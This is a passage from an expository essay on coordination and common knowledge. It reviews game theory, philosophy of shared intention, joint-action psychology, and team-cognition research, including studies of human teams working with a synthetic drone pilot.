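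The example illustrates a general result. Suppose that, in a game with finitely many players and actions, each player does strictly best by following a plan when the payoffs are common knowledge. Then there is some $p$ below 1 for which common p-belief is also enough. How close to 1 it has to be depends on the stakes. If the penalty for acting alone is 9, the email service can lose almost one message in ten, but if the penalty is 999, it must lose fewer than one in a thousand. Being able to repair a half-finished job reduces the penalty, and so the confidence that the partners need. The activity camp and its opponents can use this part of the theory equally well.

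Coordination is also harder in Rubinstein's game than in most teamwork, because Ada loses nothing when Ben opens alone and so their interests differ. Morris and Shin consider a version in which both lose $M$ whenever only one of them acts. A player should then act if the chance that the other will act is at least $M/(2M+1)$, which is always below one half. With $M$ at 9, the threshold is 47.4 per cent. If Ada gets no reply, she puts the chance that Ben got her email at 49.7 per cent, so she can open even with the endless confirmations switched on, provided she expects him to open when he hears from her. If each expects the other never to open, staying closed is still the best reply. A person and an agent that serves the person's aims are closer to the version with shared losses. Partners who can commit in advance to a rule also avoid the paradox, as computer processors do when they run their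 protocol.

The timing requirement can be relaxed too. Halpern and Moses describe messages that always arrive, either at once or after $\varepsilon$ seconds. The sender has to wait $\varepsilon$ seconds to be sure of delivery, and each further round of "knows that the other knows" takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If partners can act up to $\varepsilon$ seconds apart, they need only a weaker state, which such messages can produce. An even weaker state, *eventual common knowledge*, corresponds to actions that everyone is sure to perform sooner or later, and requires only that messages are certain to arrive eventually. The original generals can't achieve even this, because their messengers can disappear for good. No plan that ever leads to an attack can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow, though a plan can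 make this highly probable.

Morris and Shin also warn that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, even a small chance of error can stop them from acting on what they know. In their example, two friends meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, and want to be as close to each other as possible. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The friend who sees dry weather does best to stand slightly towards the restaurant, in case the forecast was wrong. The other does best to adjust in return, and the only stable arrangement is for both to go to the same spot whatever the weather.

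The practical effect is small. If the street is one unit long and the friend always goes to the end that the forecast suggests, adjusting one's own position reduces the average squared distance between them only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Friends who don't care about such a small improvement can keep the simple rule and meet 99 times out of 100.

### What people do with private, shared and common knowledge

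People don't behave like the players in Rubinstein's game. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and attempting a riskier joint venture, and varied how much participants knew about what their partner knew. There were four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, and participants were more willing to take the risk when they had common knowledge.

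*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, reports a 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues with 247 participants. Of those who had only private knowledge of the opportunity, 39 per cent chose to work together. The share was 43 per cent with one more level of knowledge, 55 per cent with two more, and 70 per cent with common knowledge. The order of these figures is more trustworthy than their exact size, because Peters and colleagues excluded 345 participants, more than they kept.

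The share of players choosing joint work rises gradually from level to level, and the last step, to common knowledge, is not much larger than the one before it. If players reasoned as Ada and Ben do, almost nobody would choose joint work at any finite level, and the share would jump at common knowledge. Common knowledge also falls well short of guaranteeing success. If two people with common knowledge chose independently at the 70 per cent rate, both would choose joint work only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for two people with private knowledge. Common knowledge therefore predicts human coordination rather well, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

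It is less clear that people coordinate by reasoning about each other's minds. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, note that corals release their eggs and sperm together in response to the full moon, and that a public signal might prompt people to coordinate just as directly. To test whether people infer nested knowledge from public events, they had participants read about characters who witnessed something such as a car crash. When two characters saw it together, participants were on average 87.7 per cent certain that the characters knew of the crash. Their certainty fell to 76.2 per cent for two levels of nested belief, then only slightly further, to 74.1 per cent for four levels and 72.5 per cent for six. Participants rated these nested beliefs much lower when one character had found out without the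 other's knowledge.

Participants also judged whether a belief nested to any depth would be justified. They said it would be 63.3 per cent of the time for public events and 23.3 per cent of the time when one character had found out secretly, although the second figure should have been zero. People seem to have a usable sense of what is public but sometimes to apply it to things that are not, which can easily cause miscoordination. These results concern what people think about other people, and a person may well misjudge what is "public" to an AI agent more often.

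### Does anyone have common knowledge?

In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman doubts that people ever have common knowledge. The argument uses two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, who are on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat. If the boat's mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is 100 cm or shorter, pays $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, so it is obvious to both that it is taller than 100 cm.

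But eyesight varies a little. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 3 per cent shorter, or 291 cm, to Columba. If it did look 291 cm tall to her, for all she would know it looks about 282 cm tall to him. Lederman repeats the step 37 times, and $300 \times 0.97^{37}$ is about 97. So by the 38th level of "they both know that they both know", the pair no longer know that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They therefore can't have common knowledge of this fact, even though it is in plain view, and if they can't, neither can ordinary people looking at a candle.

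One reply is to challenge the assumption that, however the mast looks to Roman, he can never rule out that it looks slightly shorter to Columba. Perhaps he sometimes can, and a chain of 37 links fails if the assumption is false at any one of them. The philosopher Richmond Thomason instead defends common knowledge and similar attitudes as useful idealisations. On that view, the sailboat is no more a problem for common knowledge than friction is for a physics that leaves it out. One could also retreat to common p-belief, but Lederman argues that this concedes too much, because the case for common p-belief relies on the partners being commonly certain of something. In the shop example, Ada and Ben would have to be commonly certain of how the email service works, and a version of the sailboat argument threatens that as well.

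Whether Lederman is right may not matter for what coordination requires. Roman should press if he thinks there is at least a one in eleven chance that Columba will, and anyone in his position would do so without hesitating. If Lederman is wrong, people often have common knowledge and the requirement is easy to meet. If he is right, people coordinate all the time without common knowledge, so everyday joint action doesn't require it.

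*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* offers an explanation of how they manage. The proof that rational generals attack only with common belief in the attack also assumes that they commonly believe each other to be rational, where being rational means attacking only if one believes the other will attack. Lederman constructs models without that assumption in which both generals are rational and attack after finitely many messages. One of them might think that any sensible person would attack after receiving three messages, and that the other general is sensible. This doesn't contradict Halpern and Moses, since the generals in these models have no guarantee of attacking together, and one might attack alone on a night with fewer messages.

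### What the theorems mean by "knows"

Halpern and Moses use "knowledge" in a much weaker sense than the everyday one. In their main definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that the processor can't distinguish from the present one. The processor need not be aware of the fact or compute anything. For example, if two lamps are on perfectly synchronised timers and always light together, then whenever they are lit they have common knowledge, by this definition, that both are lit. They have it without having matching concepts or any beliefs about each other.

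The proof that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge therefore concerns information, specifically which possibilities each partner's circumstances must rule out. It sets no condition on how either partner stores that information, so a person and an AI agent with completely different internal representations could meet the requirement. Halpern and Moses observe that when processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all. A shared workspace could serve the same purpose for a person and an AI agent, as long as both read it and act on it.

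The requirement also applies only when the guarantee is strict. "Only rather strong notions of coordination" need common knowledge, according to Halpern and Moses, and most work that people do with agents doesn't require coordination that strong. The shop owner and the agent deleting unused accounts took turns, and nothing depended on their acting at the same instant. The theorems don't cover what went wrong there, because they assume that a message means the same thing to its sender and its receiver. The generals agree on what "attack at dawn" means and worry only about whether the message arrived. The instruction to remove unused accounts did arrive, but the owner and the agent had different accounts in mind, and more confirmations of delivery would not have revealed this.

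## How do action-oriented theories explain coordination?

Two strangers walking side by side down a busy street may keep the same pace and take care not to bump into each other. Two friends out for a walk do the same, but the friends are walking together. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains the difference by a *shared intention*, which the friends have and the strangers lack. According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, two people share an intention to cook dinner if they meet these conditions:

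1. Each intends that they cook dinner.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Plans mesh if it is possible to carry out all of them. One cook can plan to bake a fish and the other to make a salad without either knowing the other's recipe, but their plans wouldn't mesh if both cooks needed the whole oven at seven. Even Bratman's theory, which is about states of mind, requires only a common aim and plans that mesh, so the cooks can picture the rest of the job differently.

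In 1992 Bratman presented his conditions as both necessary and sufficient. By 1997 he claimed only that they were sufficient, because shared intention "might be multiply realizable", meaning that other combinations of attitudes might also constitute it. If Lederman is right that nobody has common knowledge, nobody meets the third condition, but people may still share intentions in some other way.

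Bratman builds shared intention out of the planning abilities that people use when they act alone. John Searle adds a special attitude, "we-intention," and Margaret Gilbert adds joint commitment, which brings obligations to one's partner. In AI research, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, defined joint commitment in a logic of belief, action and time, and argued that members of a team must keep track of how the whole effort is going.

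These theories seem too demanding for some joint actions and too coarse for others. Pacherie (2013) points out in *Intentional joint agency* that young children appear to cooperate intentionally long before they master the reasoning about other minds that shared intention usually presupposes. Butterfill describes a couple clinking plastic beakers of wine on a beach. Their intentions may explain why both are on the beach, but not how they bring the beakers together at the right instant without spilling.

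### Lifting a basket

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, try to say what acting jointly is without committing to any particular mental states. They use the idea of a *collective goal*, an outcome to which several agents' actions are directed, and not only in the sense that each action is directed to it separately. Butterfill (2025) gives a sufficient condition in the teaching notes *Lecture 09*. Actions have a collective goal if they are coordinated and coordination of that type would normally make the outcome more likely. A shared intention can coordinate actions in this way, but so can other things.

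In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) describe what each partner must have in mind in simple cases, such as two people lifting a picnic basket into a car by its two handles. One of them has to represent the goal of getting the basket into the car and her own task of raising her handle so that the other person can keep up. She must also realise that her task won't achieve the goal by itself. Vesper and colleagues write this as "ME + X", where X may be another agent or some other force. She doesn't have to represent X's task or think of X as having intentions, so X could presumably be a robot.

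Vesper and colleagues take their animal example from Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), who gave chimpanzees a shelf of food that moved only if two of them pulled the ends of a rope at about the same time. The chimpanzees succeeded, and also chose the better partners. Vesper and colleagues point out that a chimpanzee could succeed by pulling only when the rope tightened, without any idea of its partner's task. This explanation is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that it is correct.

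More precise coordination also requires partners to monitor and predict. Sebanz (2009) notes that people who only reacted to each other could never pass a ball or carry a tray of glasses smoothly, because a reaction comes too late. Vesper and colleagues suggest that people predict a movement by running the processes they would use to make it themselves. If so, they should predict their own movements best. Keller, Knoblich and Repp (2007) found that professional pianists playing duets with recordings kept better time with their own recordings than with another pianist's.

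This result also partly supports representational theories. The recording couldn't adjust to the live player, so coordination depended entirely on the player's predictions, and players predicted best when the recording was their own. Similar internal models may therefore help partners coordinate even if coordination doesn't require them.

Partners can also make prediction easier. Vesper and colleagues use the term *coordination smoothers* for changes in behaviour, or uses of objects, that reliably simplify coordination. In a study by Goebl and Palmer (2009), pairs of pianists kept time worst when they could hear only themselves. When the experimenters reduced what they could hear, the pianists raised their fingers higher and moved their heads more closely in time. Dividing up the work is another smoother. Brennan and colleagues (2008) had pairs search a display together, and the pairs did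 best when each partner could see where the other was looking, while talking to each other didn't help.

Much of this may not apply to AI agents. Motor simulation depends on experience of making the movement. For example, infants who could crawl showed more signs of simulating another infant's crawling than another infant's walking. An agent's owner has no bodily experience of running a database query, so they must predict what the agent will do in some other way, such as by reading its plan. Vesper and colleagues also acknowledge that their account makes no precise predictions about long-term planning. They think theories of language and intention are better suited to partners who are separated in time or space and don't know the details of each other's actions, as is usually the case when someone leaves an agent to work overnight.

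### Entrainment

The simplest mechanism is entrainment, in which rhythmic actions synchronise. People in neighbouring rocking chairs do this, and so do male fiddler crabs waving their claws to attract mates. It can happen without people intending or noticing it, and sometimes even when they try to prevent it.

Entrainment works through continual small corrections, since nobody repeats a movement with exactly the same timing. Suppose that two people tap at the same speed but one taps slightly ahead of the other, and let $d_n$ be the gap between their $n$th taps. Before the next tap, one of them corrects a fraction $a$ of the gap and the other a fraction $b$. Ignoring random variation, the new gap is

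$$d_{n+1} = (1-a-b)\,d_n.$$

Suppose two people tapping together are 40 milliseconds apart. If each corrects a quarter of the gap, it shrinks to 20 milliseconds, then 10. If each corrects all of it, the early tapper waits 40 milliseconds while the late one speeds up by 40, and they keep swapping places for as long as both correct in full. The partners' corrections therefore have to be compatible, even though the partners don't need matching representations of the task. An owner and an agent could similarly overcorrect if both adjust the same spreadsheet to make up for the same error.

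Entrainment needs repetition, so it can't explain how the couple clink beakers once. Butterfill suggests that more flexible coordination mechanisms are less precise. Entrained musicians can stay within tens of milliseconds of each other, but only in a rhythm. Motor simulation works without a rhythm but is less precise. Shared intentions work in the widest range of situations and are the least precise. Butterfill's tentative explanation is that flexibility requires people to represent more abstract goals, which takes more mental effort and makes their timing more variable.

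Apart from entrainment, these accounts all place representations inside each partner. The woman with the basket, for example, has a goal and a task in mind. The accounts don't require her representations to match her partner's, although partners' representations may sometimes overlap. Experiments show that people sitting side by side often represent a neighbour's task when they don't need to, and that their own performance then suffers as if they were doing both tasks. Butterfill also discusses a conjecture that, in some joint actions, each partner forms a motor plan for the whole action and the two plans match, though he describes the evidence as still quite limited. If the conjecture is right, some of the fastest human coordination relies on shared content, although neither partner has to know that it is shared. *A joint action perspective on embodiment* (van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich,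 2016) suggests a compromise in which people represent only the parts of a partner's contribution that they need for coordination.

### Plans, charts and whole teams

Another group of theories looks beyond what happens inside each partner. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use a plan as one resource among several and work out the details from their situation, rather than executing the plan. Part of her evidence came from people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system inferred what they were doing from the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button, and compared these with a plan its designers had written. When users discussed their confusion aloud, a human helper would have heard them and stepped in, but the system couldn't detect what they said.

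Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg, in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (the study of computer-supported cooperative work), reply that Suchman's view is compatible with Clark's, because partners can treat a plan as a local convention. They gave ten groups of three students three minutes to plan, then had them search a campus for a virtual object, using tablet computers that let them annotate a shared map. Afterwards, the players watched a replay and explained how they had known what their partners were doing. They mentioned the plan most often, followed by messages. This suggests that agreeing in advance helps even when people have to improvise. But interviews tend to capture what people remember and can put into words, so the players may have left out adjustments they made without noticing.

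In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins described how a US Navy crew fixed its ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks, another wrote the numbers in a log, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The sailors and their instruments together worked out the position, although none of the sailors did the whole calculation. Hutchins called this distributed cognition. The sailors may still have needed shared knowledge. They moved from one job to the next as they gained experience, so their knowledge overlapped, and Hutchins thought this overlap helped them catch one another's mistakes.

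Interactive Team Cognition, a theory associated with the psychologist Nancy Cooke, applies similar thinking to teams. Cooke (2015) explains in *Team Cognition as Interaction* that researchers had usually traced a team's thinking to what its members know and how that knowledge is distributed among them. The theory instead holds that team cognition is an activity that exists in the members' interactions, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it can't be separated from the context in which the team works. On this view, a researcher studying an emergency control room would record who passes what information to whom, and how soon, rather than average the staff's scores on a test.

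Cooke's first claim is partly a decision about how to use the word "cognition". Someone who uses it only for what happens inside heads could accept all of Cooke's observations about teams and still reject the claim. The advice about measurement is easier to test, because it is worth following only if researchers can learn things about performance from records of interaction that tests of knowledge don't show.

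### A theory built on Clark's

The activity camp's most detailed account of teamwork takes much of its theory from the representation camp. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) set out to extend Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They count an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. By this definition, two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly.

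Joint activity begins with what Klein and colleagues call the *basic compact*, an often unspoken agreement to support coordination. Each party accepts that it may have to set aside some of its own short-term goals, help repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. They illustrate this with a convoy example adapted from Cohen and Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If a third person made the arrangement, Bob may be unsure whether Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and give up. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. Either conclusion would be sensible, but Bob wouldn't get home. If they had agreed directly, each would have expected the other to signal before leaving.

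Once people have a compact, they need three more things. The first is *interpredictability*, each person's ability to predict with reasonable accuracy what the others will do and how long it will take. The second is enough common ground. For example, a relay runner can shout "stick" without explaining that the baton is coming and that the next runner should reach back for it. The third is *directability*, the ability to change what a partner is doing as conditions and priorities change. Alice might signal to Bob to move over before a turning.

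Klein and colleagues describe common ground as perhaps the most important basis for interpredictability, so their framework is a hybrid. A finding that teams fail when they lose common ground would support it as much as Clark's view. But Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a process in which partners test, update and repair their understanding, and explicitly not as "a state of having the same knowledge, data, and goals". They also think that differences in perspective may improve a team's work by forcing its members to reconcile them. The framework therefore conflicts with the claim that partners must have the same picture of the task, but it is consistent with Clark's more modest view that they need enough in common for their purposes.

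An action can look right even if whoever took it did not understand the message, as when the shop's agent removed the correct 40 accounts. Klein and colleagues should therefore be more cautious about the claim they borrow from Clark, that success at a higher level of communication is evidence of success at the levels below. Clark's levels, from lowest to highest, are noticing, hearing, understanding and acting on a message.

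### An artery on a screen

In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) wanted to abandon Clark's concept of common ground. They had difficulty applying his theory to a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery and concluded that common ground was "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism".

*Dissecting Common Ground*, which they wrote earlier with Charles Goodwin and Paul Feltovich, describes such difficulties in a surgical team removing a gall bladder using a camera inside the patient. The senior surgeon had done at least 1,200 of these operations, the resident had taken part in 80 or 90, and a medical student was attending surgery for the first time. To avoid serious complications, the team had to identify the cystic artery correctly before clipping and cutting it. The resident had to point six times to what he took to be the artery on the screen before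 the student gave a tentative sign of seeing it. Then the senior surgeon said "That may be right", which the resident took to mean that it might be the right hepatic artery, a different vessel. They agreed to keep looking.

Clark and Marshall would say that the resident was trying to turn an object that the student could locate into one that both were attending to. But even with good eyesight and a clear view, a newcomer may not be able to pick out the artery from the surrounding tissue. If "locatable" means that the student can already see the image as the surgeon does, the theory assumes the shared understanding that it is supposed to explain. There is also little evidence that the student ever saw what the resident was pointing at, apart from his saying so. Nova and colleagues report Koschmann and LeBaron's more general complaint that nobody can observe common ground, directly or indirectly.

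Nova and colleagues answer that people can observe much of their common ground, including explicit agreements and visible objects. This is only partly convincing, because the experts in the operating theatre could see the object and still disagreed about what it was. Koschmann (2016) later renewed the criticism in *The Trouble with Common Ground*, arguing that Clark's model doesn't adequately explain how meaning emerges for each participant during an interaction.

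The case is good evidence that people can wrongly presume common ground and find out by accident. The resident and the senior surgeon discovered their difference only because the resident was teaching someone else. But what happened next is hard to explain without mentioning beliefs. The remark "That may be right" changed the course of the operation because the resident had taken a structure for the cystic artery and the senior surgeon doubted it. Feltovich seems to have drawn a moderate conclusion, since he later co-wrote the framework with Klein. The framework cites the case as a warning that people looking at the same scene may falsely think they interpret it the same way.

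### What partners take for granted

Some critics of shared knowledge object mainly to how much weight researchers give it. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) argue in *Awareness and teamwork in computer-supported collaborations* that people share activities as well as concepts. Their example is a committee designing a town park. Its members have different expertise and learn what the task involves as they go, so nobody could list in advance what they all need to know. Common knowledge can even be harmful, because groups tend to focus on what every member already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Carroll and colleagues still include common ground among the things collaborators need, along with shared working practices, goodwill built up through past dealings, and the development of people and teams over a long project.

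Tenenberg, Roth and Socha make the opposite complaint, that theories of action leave out too much. Schmidt's *Treacherous ground*, which replies to them, summarises their objection to accounts that look only at what is publicly available and treat other people's intentions as a black box.

This objection has force because partners sometimes act on silence. Klein and colleagues note that partners who follow a common script can learn from what someone doesn't do. If a lookout is supposed to shout when a car comes, no shout means that the road is clear. A recording of the two partners would contain nothing at that moment, so a researcher could explain why one of them stepped into the road only by knowing what that person expected. Similarly, the shop owner may have taken the agent's lack of questions as a sign that it had understood. But the agent asked nothing because it had found nothing to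 ask about, which didn't mean that it had understood.

Defenders of action-oriented theories can accept this argument and keep their main claim, because it shows that each partner must have expectations, not that the expectations must match. A driver who slows down when the brake lights ahead come on needs to know what brake lights mean, but can respond correctly even if the driver in front touched the pedal by accident. The lookout's silence, by contrast, is informative only if the lookout also knows about the arrangement. Coordination that depends on interpreting silence therefore needs more shared content than coordination in which partners can watch each other act.

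### What these theories predict

If action-oriented theories are right, coordination should fail most often where partners can't see or correct each other's actions. The results for pianists who could hear only themselves fit this prediction, but they also fit Clark's theory, which predicts that partners do worse when they have less evidence of understanding. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could give half the pairs the same definition of a task and half conflicting definitions, then let half of each group preview actions and stop them before they take effect. If action-oriented theories are right, conflicting definitions should do much less damage to pairs who have the preview. Equal damage with and without the preview would count against these theories. People would need to be able to interpret the preview, since the surgical student was watching the screen and still gave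 no sign of seeing the structure until the resident had pointed it out six times.

These theories also predict that partners can succeed without having the same knowledge. The literal claim is easy to confirm, since one cook can bake a fish without knowing how to make the other's salad. A riskier prediction is that partners with different jobs will do as well with complementary knowledge as with the same knowledge, provided each can find and use what the other knows. Carroll and colleagues describe an office in which everyone learns a machine's basic functions and each person masters a few advanced ones. This arrangement works only if people know whom to ask, so they still need some shared knowledge. The prediction would fail if teaching everyone everything regularly produced better results, even after accounting for the time and money spent on training.

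The most distinctive prediction comes from Interactive Team Cognition, which implies that the way a team exchanges information and adjusts should predict how well it recovers from a disruption better than a test of what its members know. Part of a test may go out of date when the situation changes. If the shop owner decides one afternoon to keep every account with an unspent gift card, an agent's perfect score on the morning's rules won't show whether it will notice the new instruction and stop a deletion already under way. A fair comparison would take both measurements from the same teams before the disruption. Good information exchange is part of recovering well, so a researcher who recorded a team's interactions only during recovery would be measuring the recovery itself.

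## What predicts performance in human and human-machine teams?

For more than thirty years, team researchers have measured what teams know and what they do, mostly in all-human teams. Their best-known measure of knowledge grew out of a 1990 observation by the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas that expert teams can often coordinate without talking. They attributed this to a *shared mental model*, meaning that members have similar knowledge of the task and the team, so each can anticipate what the others will need. Members can have a shared mental model without knowing that they do, so it is a weaker requirement than Clark's common ground.

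### Measuring agreement

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers give team members a task that should reveal it. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) describes three steps. Researchers first find out what each member knows, for example by having members rate how closely pairs of task concepts relate, fill in a questionnaire or sort cards. Next, they work out how each member organises those concepts, often with Pathfinder, a program that turns ratings into a network of linked concepts. Finally, they compare the members, for example by measuring how far their networks overlap. About half of the studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus collected skipped the second step.

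*Similarity* is how closely members' answers match each other, and *accuracy* is how closely they match a standard, usually an expert's answers. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* describes an exercise in which members of a surgical team privately sort 20 tasks, such as inserting a urinary catheter and closing the incision, by when each should happen and who should do it. Researchers can score the answers for similarity or accuracy.

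Two team members can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the owner of the online shop hires two assistants, Nadia and Tom, and all three rate how closely some concepts are related, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (very closely).

| Pair of concepts | Nadia | Tom | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused account and last login | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unused account and last order | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Last login and last order | 2 | 2 | 2 |

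Nadia's and Tom's ratings have a correlation of almost 1, the highest possible, but their correlations with the owner's ratings are −0.85 and −0.89. A real study would use many more pairs. Either assistant could take over a half-finished batch from the other without discussing it, but both would delete customers who had placed orders.

If two team members both match the standard perfectly, they must also match each other. Teams whose members know their jobs will therefore tend to score high on similarity and perform well, even if the sharing itself contributes nothing. Keysar raised the same objection to experiments on common ground. To find out what similarity adds, a researcher would have to compare teams whose members are equally accurate.

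### What the meta-analyses found

Team researchers distinguish *process*, what members do to coordinate (such as planning, monitoring progress and backing each other up), from *performance*, how well the team meets its goals. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. After correction for measurement error, measures of team cognition correlated .43 with process and .38 with performance. A correlation of .38 means that differences in team cognition account for about 14 per cent of the variation in performance. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies and found slightly weaker correlations.

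"Team cognition" in these analyses includes *transactive memory* as well as shared mental models. In transactive memory, members know different things and know who knows what, like the office workers who each master a few of a machine's advanced functions.

| Measure of knowledge | Link to process | Link to performance |
|---|---|---|
| All team cognition, 65 studies | .43 | .38 |
| All team cognition, 128 studies | .38 | .35 |
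| Similar or accurate knowledge, 65 studies | .29 | .32 |
| Similar or accurate knowledge, 128 studies | .32 | .39 |
| Transactive memory, 65 studies | .62 | .44 |
| Transactive memory, 128 studies | .44 | .29 |
| Shared mental models, 23 studies | .22 | .33 |
| – from ratings of pairs of concepts | .27 | .23 |
| – from concept maps or card sorting | .17 | .31 |
| – from questionnaires | −.05 | .39 |

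In the first analysis, transactive memory predicted performance better than similar or accurate knowledge did. This favoured the activity camp's prediction that partners with different jobs would do at least as well with complementary knowledge as with identical knowledge. In the second analysis, the order reversed. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and dispersed, and so depend more on a common understanding of the job, but this is a guess made after seeing the result. Because the ranking changed when more studies were included, it is weak evidence for either side.

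Some of the knowledge measures also cover interaction. In a popular questionnaire on transactive memory, members rate how well their team coordinates, as well as how specialised and credible its members are. In the 2010 analysis, such broad measures had a correlation of .68 with process, compared with .55 for measures of specialisation alone. People who say their team coordinates well are likely to be in a team that does, regardless of what its members know.

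The last row of the table shows that questionnaire measures of shared mental models have almost no link to process but a solid link to performance. This is the oddest result in the table, because if shared mental models help teams by improving coordination, a measure unrelated to process shouldn't predict performance well. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that only methods that capture how members organise their knowledge predict process, whereas any method predicts performance. Alternatively, questionnaires may partly pick up the confidence of teams that are doing well. However, each of the two questionnaire figures is based on only five or six studies, and the results for process vary so widely that their average means little.

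The strength of the correlation also depends on how researchers measure performance. In the larger 2010 analysis, team cognition correlated at .44 with performance as judged by supervisors or team members, and at .31 with objective results such as a simulation score. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this gap, partly because signs that team members think alike may influence the people who rate them. The .31 figure is therefore safer to use.

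### Flying a drone together

Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and their colleagues measured knowledge and interaction in the same teams. Each team of three operates a simulated reconnaissance drone to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator tells the pilot about restrictions along the route. The pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports when the picture is good enough to move on. Nobody can photograph a target alone, and researchers can record who passes on what information and when. *Team coordination dynamics* uses such records to track how a team's coordination changes from moment to moment, whereas a test of shared mental models would give a single score.

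In Gorman and Cooke's *Changes in team composition after a break*, some people returned from the break to their old team and others to a new mix of members. Mixing hurt performance only briefly after the break, and it improved team process. Cooke adds that the teams' knowledge did not change. Interaction can therefore change while measured knowledge stays the same, which is hard to explain if a team's interaction simply follows from what its members know.

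The result also fits poorly with Interactive Team Cognition, the theory that a team's thinking consists in its interaction, because the mixed teams had better process but worse scores just after the break. Gorman and Cooke interpret the lower scores as a tradeoff for flexibility, since members who can no longer rely on settled routines learn to coordinate in more than one way. Common-ground theory correctly predicts that changing partners hurts performance, though it gives less reason to expect process to improve.

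*Training adaptive teams* is a better test because the researchers controlled how teams prepared. Some teams practised a fixed procedure, some learned each other's jobs (*cross-training*), and some had their coordination disrupted during practice so they had to find other ways to work (*perturbation training*). The teams flew nine missions, three of which tested how they coped with something new. Perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams gained more shared knowledge of teamwork and had the highest average score in the third test. Teams trained on a fixed procedure adapted least well.

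Shared knowledge was therefore of some use, but the training that increased it was not the best preparation for surprises. Part of this result may be due to practice, since perturbation-trained teams had practised dealing with disruption, which is close to what the tests required, and cross-trained teams had not. The experiment is good evidence for practising with disruptions, but weaker evidence about whether interaction matters more than knowledge in general, because the training methods differed in more than one respect.

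### A synthetic pilot

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, replaced the human pilot in a three-person team with a computer model of a pilot that communicated by text message. They compared ten of these teams with ten that had a novice human pilot and ten in which an experimenter played an experienced pilot. Teams with the synthetic pilot achieved about the same overall mission scores as teams with a novice, but they dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot did best.

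One likely reason for the inefficiency is that the synthetic pilot was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed. Researchers distinguish *pushing* information (offering it unprompted) from *pulling* it (asking for it). Pulling can slow a team down, since a photographer who has to ask for every change of height loses time at every target. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on human teams, which generally did better when members volunteered information. High-performing teams also asked fewer questions and still got everything they needed. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) reported that pushing information was also associated with better performance in the drone task, and that teams with a synthetic pilot did less of it.

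Pushing information requires knowledge of what a teammate needs, so this finding favours the activity camp less than it seems to. To tell the photographer the height before she asks, the pilot has to know that she needs it and roughly when. But the pilot doesn't have to know everything she knows, such as how to focus a camera.

Demir and colleagues also examined how regular the teams' coordination was. Teams with the synthetic pilot were the most rigid, teams with the novice were the least stable, and teams with the experienced pilot, which performed best, fell in between. Too much flexibility can be as harmful as too little, because teammates can't anticipate someone who does the job differently every time. The experienced pilot was also better at flying, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the pattern of coordination.

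Lematta compared only teams that had a synthetic pilot. The teams flew ten missions in which the researchers introduced failures in the automation and in the synthetic pilot. High-performing teams showed more variety in what their messages contained and who sent them to whom. This fits the idea that exploring different ways of interacting helps a team recover. But Lematta grouped the teams by their performance, so the variety may instead be a result of coping well, which could give a team more time to explore.

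The synthetic pilot predates today's language models and could handle only limited language. Current agents can volunteer information if told to, so the finding that machines volunteer less of it may already be out of date. Volunteering information should still help, because the benefit comes from the task, in which one team member regularly has information that another needs.

### Giving the questionnaire to a machine

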